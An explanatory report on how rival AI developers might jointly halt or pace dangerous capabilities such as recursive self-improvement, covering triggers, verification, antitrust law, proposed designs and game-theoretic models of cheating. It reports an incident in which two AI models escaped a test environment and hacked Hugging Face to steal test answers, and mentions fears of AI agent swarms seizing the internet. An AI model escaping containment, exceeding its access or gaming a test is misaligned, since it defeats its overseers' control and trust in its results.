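# How Rival AI Developers Could Jointly Halt a Dangerous Capability

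## Why rival developers would halt together, and what a joint halt needs

A joint halt is an agreement or common rule under which rival developers of artificial intelligence stop specified work at the same time and under the same conditions. The work could be anything that would give a model a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems or designing biological weapons. For years the idea came mainly from academics and critics of the industry. In 2026 founders and chief scientists of the leading companies took it up, and practical questions followed: whether competitors can legally stop together, whether they would keep their word, whether anyone could verify that they had, and what should trigger a halt.

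The rivals are the frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest level of capability. The American companies named most often are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The hardest thing for them to stop is recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. No system could do so when the essay was written. It describes a partial version inside Anthropic, where the company's model, Claude, does a growing share of the work and people still choose the direction.

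Anthropic's figures give an idea of how partial this automation is. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The models were weaker at judgment. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and its best model proposed a better next step in 64% of them. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time.

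The worry about closing the loop is misalignment, where a model's goals or behavior diverge from what its developers intended. A misaligned model that builds its successor may pass on the misalignment, and people have less time to notice it with each generation. Favaro and Clark treat this as a possibility, but they also allow that sufficiently capable and well-aligned models might solve the problem or stop when they should.

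*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that a developer should stop if it finds something dangerous enough. Problems arise when a developer stops alone.

### The trouble with stopping alone

Favaro and Clark concede that one laboratory could pause tomorrow, but say this would mainly change who is in front. The others would continue, and one of them, perhaps a less careful company, would build the dangerous system anyway. For this reason, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause on the condition that other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it.

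Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the common name for this situation. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard puzzle in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose that two companies, A and B, lead the field, and each must decide whether to stop using its newest model to build the next. A's best outcome is to continue while B stops, because A then takes the lead. Its second-best outcome is for both to stop, because neither gains on the other and the danger recedes for both. Its third-best is a race in which both continue. Its worst is to stop while B continues, because A then loses its position and the danger remains.

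A does better by continuing whether B stops or continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and end up in the race, although each would have preferred that both stop. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or misinformed. A promise alone does not help much, because each company gains by breaking it as long as the other cannot detect or penalize the breach.

The result depends, however, on how each company ranks the outcomes. A company that feared the technology enough might prefer both companies stopping even to winning the race. It would then have no reason to cheat and would need only assurance that its rival had stopped too. What a joint halt needs therefore depends partly on how dangerous the companies really believe their work to be, which outsiders can only infer.

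Some people do not accept the dilemma as an excuse. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He is partly right, because a short delay by one company need not be ruinous. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, with no matching promise from any other developer, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended stop, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen to a company that stood still for a year.

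### The five parts

Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They add that each party must be able to verify that the others have stopped, and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. An agreement therefore needs five parts: a trigger, an adjudicator, verification, consequences for defection, and a release condition.

The trigger is the event or measurement that the agreement defines in advance as starting the halt. It could be an incident like the one in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. The trigger could also be a score, such as a level on an index of capabilities.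 A score can start the halt before anything has gone wrong, but a developer can train its model to do badly on the test. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, this is detectable provided that auditors can examine the company's internal research.

The developers then need an adjudicator, a person or body that decides whether events have met the trigger or, later, the release condition. The July incident shows why. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to stop development at a "critical" tier of risk until its controls are better. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, several outside experts thought the break-out might have reached that tier, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. A company that judges its own case can leave the question open, and each rival would want the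 definition applied strictly to the others.

Verification is how others establish that a developer has stopped. Anthropic distinguishes it from detection, a lower standard, and considers even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies under arms control. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and its inputs are general-purpose, so a company may hold them for innocent reasons. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent, but they note that such regimes took decades to build and do not think AI developers have that long.

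Defection means continuing or resuming halted work in breach of the agreement. A developer that defects while the others wait may take the lead, so the penalty has to outweigh a very large gain. It might be a fine, the loss of something the defector needs, or an end to the halt, with everyone else resuming work. Ending the halt takes no effort to arrange, but it punishes the defector by restarting the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. None of these penalties applies to an outsider, meaning a developer that never joined the agreement.

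The release condition sets out what developers must show before they may resume halted work. Without one, a temporary halt has no agreed end, and companies that fear a permanent ban have good reason not to sign. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 has a rudimentary release condition. The company wants better alignment and better security around its model weights, the learned settings that make up a model, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with the progress by January. Anthropic is again judging its own compliance. That may be enough for a voluntary delay, but a rival waiting for permission to resume would want to know how much progress is required.

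### What stops, and how far

Much of the discussion in 2026 concerns pacing rather than halting. Pacing limits the speed of capability gains without stopping development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in essays of September and November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but wants the field to slow down.

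The line between a halt and pacing is less sharp in practice. AI Futures Project describes a temporary pause on all improvement of frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend their entire computing capacity on serving customers. If the required share were lowered to 70%, the same rule would become a form of pacing. A pacing rule can also halt one particular activity, for example by banning the use of any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. Such rules need most of what a joint halt needs, especially verification.

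The effect of a halt also depends on which activity stops. A halt on training prevents companies from building new models. A halt on internal use lets a company keep a model but forbids using it, especially to build the next one. A halt on release keeps a model from the public but lets the company's staff use it freely.

Anthropic's announcement of November 30 touched on all three, and the press did not always separate them. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) described a postponement of pretraining, the first stage of training, with no change to the models already on sale. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. On internal use, Nolan reported that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successor,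 and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

Halting release would do the least to stop recursive self-improvement, because the process takes place inside the company. One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Halting training would do much more, but it would still leave room for progress. The AI Futures Project warns that even under a full pause, companies might stockpile data for later training runs, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. Halting internal use would target self-improvement most directly, but it is probably also the hardest halt to police, since an inspector must look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

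### Why antitrust law comes into it

Antitrust law is especially strict about agreements among competitors to limit output, because customers then tend to pay more for less. A joint halt has the form of such an agreement, since companies that would otherwise compete to build better models promise one another not to. Their reason may be safety, but US courts condemn some agreements between competitors without hearing the justification, under the per se rule. A company that stops on its own makes no agreement and so avoids this problem, but a lone stop achieves the least. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, wrote that coordinating a slowdown raises a host of issues, and gave antitrust as the example.

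### The employees' letter of July 2026

Penington was explaining why he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies that appeared on July 28. The signers warned that automated AI research might speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. Their only request was for the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

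The first day's list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the programmer Simon Willison was citing a total of 1,324. Measured against rough headcounts from LinkedIn, the signers counted on the first evening made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff and about 3% of OpenAI's. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously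 absent. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, however, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talking of little but doom.

The text drew objections from opposite sides. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American laboratories slowed down. Other critics accused established companies of trying to shut out newcomers, though The Next Web called that charge unproven. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the text was far too mild for the danger its signers had in mind.

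The letter commits neither its signers nor their employers to anything, so it is weak evidence that any company would stop. It is better evidence of the pressure not to slow down alone, because the signers are under that pressure themselves. They left most of what they asked for to the U.S. government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would also like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

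## The proposed designs, and the case for and against each

The signers of the July letter asked for tools and left others to design them. By December 2026 academics, executives, legislators and the White House had each proposed what should make a company observe a halt: a contract with its rivals, coordination with the government's help, a statute, its own judgment, or an agreement between countries. Some want pacing and others want a full stop.

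### A pact between companies

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most detailed scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) sets out its steps. Evaluators first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers, once notified, do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, researchers investigate the capability and put precautions in place. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

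Suppose company A's new model turns out to be able to break into well-defended networks without help. Under the scheme, A stops, and so does B, which is training a comparable model that has not failed any test. If a failed test stopped only A, A would have reason to test gently or keep quiet about the result. Because B must stop too, A loses much less by being honest, though the rule looks hard on B. The weak point is that developers can dispute which models count as "similar." Company C, with a somewhat smaller model, will say that its own is different, and every week that C works while A and B wait brings it closer to them.

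Alaga and Schuett propose four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, companies promise nothing, and any pause results from public pressure. In the second, companies sign a contract with one another, each agreeing to hire a third party to run the tests, to notify the others if a model fails, and to pause until the model meets the safety thresholds. In the third, each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tests all their frontier models. If the auditor reports that any model has failed, all the companies must pause. In the fourth, a law or regulation requires the pause.

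Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry. His evidence is mostly that asking laboratories to pause without an agreement between them has failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. The failed appeal also counts against the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which relies only on public pressure.

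A binding pact risks violating antitrust law. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause work also help to prove that competitors have agreed to hold back their products. The shared auditor could partly solve this problem. If the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion, Felstead thinks the companies could at least argue for the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harms against its benefits. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The auditor is easier to defend on practical than on legal grounds, because the pact would have an adjudicator who is not one of the rivals.

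OpenAI's charter contains a one-sided promise of a similar kind. OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead observes that the charter does not settle which projects would qualify or what counts as close. It also leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival has met the condition, which makes the promise hard for a rival to rely on.

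### Coordination with the government's help

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-step plan but did not ask anyone to stop training models. Anthropic took the first step alone by committing to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like an employee's. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate.

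He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had in mind government mediation and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

Amodei argues that extra time is worth much more now than it was in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. His urgency comes partly from the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents more capable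 than the one behind the break-in, but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his judgment, and anyone who doubts it will see less reason to hurry.

The government is involved because the companies do not trust one another to slow down. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The leading executives already agreed on an outline in July. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all favored outside testing before release and bodies to set standards, certify compliance and limit access to overly dangerous systems.

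On September 3, shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately rather than wait for Washington. The five signers of *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* are state legislators from New York, Illinois and California who led the passage of state laws on frontier AI. They want the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and make it verifiable by third parties. They still want governments to act, but expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond.

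Bores and colleagues also suggest that the laboratories work together until progress on alignment and safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. This would need a great deal of work to serve as a release condition, since there is no agreed scale for comparing the two kinds of progress. They also do not mention antitrust in their statement, and as five state legislators they cannot promise that a federal court will approve of what they have asked for.

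The companies disagreed about whether they needed a waiver. Two days after Amodei's essay, Stan reports, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. By September 18, an antitrust complaint against the companies included both the request for a waiver and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one.

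If the companies can talk without a waiver, it is fair to ask why they should get one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse. They instead propose a structure for the safety talks to follow until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Felstead takes nearly the opposite view. In an earlier article in Lawfare, he argued that the mere fear of enforcement deters cautious companies from cooperating, in a field where competition already rewards cutting corners on safety. Congress could protect safety collaboration in advance, for example with an exemption modeled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. But Felstead does not want a general exemption either, and he would attach conditions to a narrow one to keep companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The U.S. Chamber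 of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to its contributors in November, and one of the two answers it suggested was that no exemption is needed because existing principles are already enough to identify genuine cooperation.

Both sides of this dispute may be overestimating how much the waiver matters. It would allow companies to make an agreement, but they would still have to settle when to stop, who decides, and what happens to a company that continues.

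### Whether the leader should set the pace

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the source of the plan as much as to its contents. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed regulating the race. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's November public offering.

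Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors and backs this with the threat of heavy fines. Without such a requirement, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Pay is part of the problem, since Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does the same work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs.

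Amodei can answer some of this. He asked governments to require the same of Anthropic's rivals, and those rivals did not treat the plan as a trap. Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with his call to slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. OpenAI had already accepted Karpf's principle in its June 2026 *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which holds that democratic processes, not any one laboratory or company, should decide the pace of AI. However, agreeing to a general call is easy, and none of these companies had yet seen a rule that would require it to give something up.

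Whether pacing favors the leader depends on how the rule is written. A uniform limit on the rate of improvement would tend to keep developers in their current order, with Anthropic in front. A limit on only the most capable models would restrict the leader most and let others catch up. Karpf's objection is therefore strongest against a rule that the leading company drafts and can change, and it is a good argument for putting the rule into law.

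### A statute

By November, Amodei was calling for federal legislation, which his second essay outlines in five principles. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a wait before a new model may help build its successor. The fifth principle is to pace frontier development as a whole.

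Unlike a pact, a statute can bind a company that would never agree to sign one, at least within the country's borders. It also removes most of the antitrust problem, because a company that stops work to comply with the law has not conspired with anyone. For this reason, Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution. In his example, which is simpler than Amodei's, Congress would require frontier developers to stop development when a model crosses specified capability thresholds. This would be a true joint halt, close to the last of Alaga and Schuett's versions.

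Two details of the November essay, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly answer Karpf's suspicion. Amodei proposes that federal law should mostly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complies with the law should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. An incumbent trying to protect itself would normally ask instead for a single federal rule that overrides state laws and a shield against lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points, although he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate.

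The usual objection to a national law is that it would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States can restrain China by other means and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills aimed at restraining China, one of them on chip security. His argument depends on the size of the American lead, since a lead of a few months could cover a short wait before each new model but not a two-year halt.

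The other difficulty is getting a law passed at all. Felstead thought in June that action by Congress was the least likely remedy in the near term. In September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI and thought significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Both wrote before the November elections, so their forecasts may be out of date. Even if Congress acted, the law would be hard to draft. A threshold written into the statute could be obsolete within a year at the current rate of progress, so legislators would probably have to let an agency set and revise it. The agency would need staff who understand the models as well as the companies do, so the salary problem Karpf raised would apply here too.

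### Each company on its own

The administration answered Amodei's first essay within days. Saunders (2026) collects the replies in *AIPolitics 29*. David Sacks, who built the administration's hands-off approach to AI, told the companies to go ahead, since they were the frontier, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said the companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe. Kevin Hassett, speaking for the administration, said it was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown.

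President Trump was less interested in any slowdown. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He thought the dire warnings were exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces," according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" instead of guardrails.

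None of them offered the waiver Amodei had asked for, and Sacks's reply amounted to a refusal. Saunders remarks that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted. The AI bill that House leaders scheduled for a vote that week was about who pays for the electrical equipment data centers need.

This position has a reasonable case behind it. The companies know their systems better than any agency does, and no law forces them to train a more powerful model. A company that slows down alone runs little antitrust risk, and the government does not have to build a regulator that might misjudge the problem or remain after it is solved. Trump has a further reason, since Garekar describes him as treating AI leadership as a contest with China and light regulation as the way to stay ahead. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and the contest is real would not want a joint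 halt, however well designed.

The companies' answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their position this way, and adds that the stock market puts pressure on them. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and AI stocks fell in the week after the executives called for restraint. A delay does not always lower a company's share price, as the rise in Anthropic's shares in November showed, but a chief executive can't count on this.

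Sacks's words could also mean that the companies should coordinate without asking, which would be poor legal advice. Even if the Justice Department declined to sue, an adviser's encouragement on social media would not protect the companies from other lawsuits. Felstead notes that state attorneys general are not bound by federal enforcement decisions, and private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages.

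Not all Republicans agreed with the administration. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah also ruled out a moratorium, but he said on the same Sunday as Johnson that the federal government needed "a much bigger role," Saunders reports. The White House shifted its position slightly during the fall. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. This goes beyond leaving safety entirely to each company, but it is not a waiver.

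### An international agreement

A US statute would bind companies only in the United States, and the coordination Amodei proposes among companies covers only democratic countries. But Anthropic's own condition for a pause, set out in a June essay that Felstead quotes, is that laboratories "in multiple countries" stop. An American halt would not meet this condition if a Chinese developer was near the frontier.

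The last step of Amodei's September plan is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Under the more specific proposal in the November essay, the United States would pursue coordination with China on safety while also "holding the line on export controls." China would have to accept limits on its pace while the United States went on restricting what China could buy. Karpf's complaint about Anthropic applies here to the United States, which would be setting terms that preserve its own lead. Amodei would presumably reply that without such a lead, the democracies could not risk slowing down at all.

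In a note to the November essay, Amodei applauds White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be a small start, since either government could use it to share the news that triggers a halt, but it would not show them whether the other had stopped.

Some campaigners think that only a verified treaty is worth having. They argue that a halt in one country hands the lead to another, and that slowing down only postpones the danger. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes the second argument in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, not knowing where the edge is. He thinks the only safe course is to stop. Amodei's first essay seemed to him like a proposal to slow to 50, but after reading the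 second he saw it as a proposal to slow only to 85.

Häggström was reacting to Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, so the waits would total 84 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. On the same assumption, those longer waits would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström's arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against the voluntary promise but a much weaker one against the proposed law.

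Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the industry's unwillingness to stop to a collective fatalism, the belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. On that view an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most anyone can do is slow development enough to get the guardrails right in time. Amodei gives other reasons. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't be. The disagreement with those who want a full stop is therefore largely about whether researchers could solve alignment with an extra year or two, and nobody has shown that they could.

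A treaty has the widest reach of the designs but is the furthest from being adopted. Garekar judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. A treaty would also need the strongest verification, because a government that signed in bad faith could help its own companies hide what they were doing, while a company that cheats on a domestic statute has no such help.

### The designs compared

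Of the five parts of a halt, the designs cover the trigger and verification most fully. They give the least detail on what happens to a company that defects.

| Design | Trigger | Adjudicator | Verification | Consequences for defection | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pact between companies (Alaga and Schuett) | A model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities | A third-party evaluator or a shared auditor | Outside tests of each company's models | Public pressure, or a claim for breach of contract if a court would enforce it | Developers reach certain safety thresholds |
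| Coordination with the government's help (Amodei; Bores and colleagues) | A standing limit on the rate of progress, for the companies to negotiate | Open; Amodei suggests government mediation | Embedded evaluators or other third parties | None in the legislators' statement | For the legislators, safety progress demonstrably overtakes the race for capability |
| Statute (Amodei; Felstead) | A much stronger model, or a capability threshold set by law | Probably a public agency | Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators | Legal penalties, with liability for harm unchanged | The end of a fixed wait, or a standard set by law |
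| Each company on its own (Sacks, Johnson) | The company's own judgment | The company | None required | Public pressure only | The company's own judgment |
| International agreement (Amodei; treaty campaigners) | For governments to negotiate | No existing body | Each side must confirm that the others have stopped | For governments to negotiate; export controls are one possible lever | For governments to negotiate |

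## Game theory: when rivals keep an agreement to stop

The penalty needed to deter defection depends on how tempting it is to cheat and how long cheating stays hidden. Game theory compares what a developer gains by cheating before it is caught with what it loses afterward.

The prisoner's dilemma describes a single decision. Under a joint halt, companies would face the same decision every month, so a company that cheats in March can suffer for it in September. Economists call this a repeated game. Even selfish companies may keep the agreement if the later loss from cheating is large enough and comes soon enough.

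### How quickly rivals must detect cheating

Suppose two companies each earn C a month while both keep the halt. A company that secretly resumes work earns more, D a month, until its rival finds out after L months and the agreement collapses. Both companies then race, and each earns P a month, which is less than C. Each company values next month's earnings at a fraction d of this month's, where d is the discount factor.

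Keeping the agreement forever is worth C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). Cheating brings D for L months and P from then on, which adds up to [D(1 − d^L) + P × d^L]/(1 − d). A company therefore does at least as well by keeping its word if C ≥ D(1 − d^L) + P × d^L. This rearranges to:

d^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The right side compares what a cheater gains each month with how far its earnings fall once its rival finds out. The left side shrinks as L grows, because a later punishment counts for less today.

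Suppose a developer earns 6 a month while both sides keep the agreement, 10 a month while it cheats undetected, and 2 a month after its rival notices and the agreement collapses. Suppose also that it values each month's earnings at 90% of the previous month's. Keeping the agreement is then worth 60 in today's terms, while cheating is worth 57.5 if the rival takes six months to notice and 61.7 if it takes seven. Detection must therefore come within six months to make cheating unprofitable. If secret work earns 20 a month instead of 10, detection must come within two months.

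| Change to the example | Longest delay in detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Cheating earns 20 a month, not 10 | 2 months |
| Keeping the halt earns 7, not 6 | 9 months |
| Racing after the collapse earns 0, not 2 | 8 months |
| The discount factor is 0.8, not 0.9 | 3 months |
| A cheater still earns 5 after its rival finds out, not 2 | 2 months |
| A cheater still earns 6 or more after its rival finds out | No delay is short enough |

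A discount factor of 0.9 a month would be extreme for an ordinary business, since it makes a dollar a year from now worth about 28 cents today. It is easier to defend if it includes the chance that the agreement will soon stop mattering, perhaps because somebody builds a decisive system. Faster progress raises that chance and so lowers the discount factor. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if AI advances very rapidly, developers may be in something closer to a single game than a repeated one, with less reason to cooperate.

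### When the defector keeps its lead

The last two rows of the table are the most troubling for AI. The basic condition assumes that a cheater falls back to P once its rival finds out. This is roughly true of a company that secretly cuts its prices, because its rivals match the cut and it stops gaining customers. But a developer that secretly trains a better model still has that model after its rivals find out.

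If the cheater goes on earning K after discovery, K replaces P in the condition. As K rises toward C, the time allowed for detection shrinks to zero. If K is at least as large as C, the cheater gains during the secret months and loses nothing afterward. Later punishment then cannot deter it, because its rivals can punish it only by racing.

Recursive self-improvement could allow a company that broke the agreement to keep extending its lead even after the others found out. If it worked in secret for three months, it might use the resulting model to speed up work on the next one, and the others would be restarting a race they were already losing. A shortage of chips could instead slow the leader and let the others catch up, but companies would have to decide whether to sign before they knew which would happen.

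Rivals who discover cheating may also decide not to restart. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower. A country that discovers cheating restarts its own program only if the position it recovers is worth the added cost and danger. Gan ran the model with risks simulated from an AI Futures Project scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause about 2%. At those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Fear of a race therefore gives rivals a reason to sign an agreement, but it can also make their threats to restart less credible.

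An outside penalty, such as a fine, punishes a cheater without requiring the other developers to restart their own work. If the penalty is smaller than the advantage gained by cheating, verification must expose the cheating before the secret work produces a useful model, which could mean within weeks.

### Cheating or bad luck

Members of a price-fixing cartel have the same problem as rival AI developers who agree to stop, because each gains by secretly breaking the agreement. Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats policing such agreements as a problem of information, since enforcement consists mostly of detecting violations. If members can detect cheating only slowly and incompletely, Stigler advises them to settle for a price not far above the competitive one, so that cheating earns little. By the same logic, developers that cannot verify a full stop might do better to agree on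 a mild limit on speed.

Cheating on a large scale is hard to hide. In Stigler's example, a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each secret price cut. With 100 customers, the chance that a rival hears of at least one cut is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. Usually, though, a seller has to infer cheating from the customers it loses, and customers also leave for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stiglers Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 could be bad luck, but losing at the same rate over 1,000 rounds, or 400 times, almost certainly means that the die is unfair.

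AI developers would have less evidence of cheating than cartel members do. A cartel member that cuts its prices takes business from rivals, who may notice, but a developer that uses a model internally to build the next one takes no customers from anyone. A six-month halt also allows few rounds of observation. Stigler's ideal method was to fix market shares and inspect each member's output. Embedded evaluators would come closest to this, though how well they could do it is a question for verification. Stigler also observed that inspection leaves clear evidence for antitrust authorities.

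Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that noisy monitoring can break an agreement that everyone is keeping. In their model, firms agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms choose a trigger price in advance. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume restricting output.

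No firm in the model ever cheats, so every breakdown results from weak demand. The firms know this, but they still have to carry out the punishment. If they excused a low price once, a firm could later overproduce and blame weak demand.

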